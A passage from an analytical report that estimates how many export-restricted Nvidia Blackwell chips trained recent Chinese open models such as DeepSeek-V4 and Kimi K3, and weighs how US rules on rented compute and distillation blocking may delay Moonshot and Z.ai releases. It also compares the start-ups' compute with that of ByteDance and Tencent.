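The fingerprints identify the kind of chip and contain no information about the number. DePue estimates the number from each model's size and the amount of training data, assuming that the Blackwells did all the training and achieved 35% of their rated speed:

| Model | Compatible chips | Estimated number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 2,500–3,800 |
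| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 4,500 | 11,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 and Ant's Ling-3.1-flash | either kind | about 3,000 together | about 8,000 |
| Five runs | | about 12,000 | 30,000 |

The fourth row is the total minus the other rows. The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, adds nothing, because Moonshot made it by training K3 further.

DePue's wider range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500 chips, so the table is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Each run would have needed 30% fewer chips if they had reached 50% of their rated speed. The researchers say they are not confident in the counts.

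Still, the estimates look reasonable next to what DeepSeek has disclosed. V4-Flash would have taken six to eight weeks and 2.5 to 5 million H100e-hours, about as much compute as V3. Kimi K3 would have taken two to three months and six to nine times as much compute as V3. Like the V3 figure, these estimates cover only the final training runs, so a company that used 4,500 Blackwells for K3 must have had other chips for experiments and for its users.

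DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the result independently, but has not named them. A 14 November review, described in Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, found that the public code covered only five sets of weights, not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard reported that the named companies had not commented. Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips may well have been offshore.

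The latest open models that DePue examined from Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper rather than Blackwell, Soha reports. The method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, which share a layout (Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*), so a match with Hopper doesn't show that the chips were legal. It also doesn't work on models whose weights are private or that keep none of their starting values. DePue found no trace at all in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash. The US official quoted by Reuters in February had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips from its models. That may have happened here, but an ordinary software change would have the same effect.

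### The rental rule and the next models

The November 2026 rule on rented compute affects these companies differently. It sets a limit of a little over 300 B200s per data centre, and DePue estimates that K3 needed more than ten times that many Blackwells. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Ascend chips.

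If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, according to a person cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The same person said that the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. The loss would not be total if BIS granted some licences. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

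Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. The company had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one of Reuters' sources said the American rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Chips were only part of the reason for the delay. The same source said GLM-5.5 was also late because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, which has slowed Moonshot too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the blocks on distillation should hurt sooner than limits on remote compute, because the blocks affect the updates between major models, while the limits would matter most for the large pre-training runs behind flagships. If Chan is right, most of the rule's effect on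 the start-ups would not appear until 2027.

### Beside the hyperscalers

Operators in Malaysia installed 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Financial Express. That is more Blackwells than DePue estimates for all five training runs combined. It equals about 90,000 H100e, eight times the estimate for K3. Tencent's reported lease with Oracle was worth about $7 billion, 47 times as much as Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal. Z.ai's compute bill for 2025 was roughly 2.3 billion yuan, about 3% of Tencent's capital expenditure that year.

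The start-ups' own figures do not line up well enough to rank them:

| Company | What the figure measures | Date | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | fleet, as SemiAnalysis estimated it | early 2025 | 24,500 |
| DeepSeek | one training run, V4-Pro | by April 2026 | 7,500 |
| Moonshot | one training run, K3 | by July 2026 | 11,000 |
| Z.ai | average rented for research | first half of 2025 | 18,000 |
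| MiniMax | average rented for training | January to September 2025 | 11,000 |

Only the comparison between Z.ai and MiniMax has much support, because both companies reported comparable spending figures for overlapping periods. Z.ai rented perhaps 1.7 times as much compute as MiniMax in 2025. DeepSeek has the largest number in the table, but that number includes the disputed H100s and is nearly two years old. Moonshot could rank anywhere. Its K3 run alone probably used as much compute as MiniMax rented on average for all its training in 2025, and nobody has estimated how much Moonshot's other work was using at the time.

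The largest figures for the four companies add up to about 65,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the 4.5 million that Chinese companies had in October 2026. All four have surely gained compute since those dates. Even if each had five times as much by October, they would have used about 7% of the national total, and most of the chips they used would have belonged to someone else.
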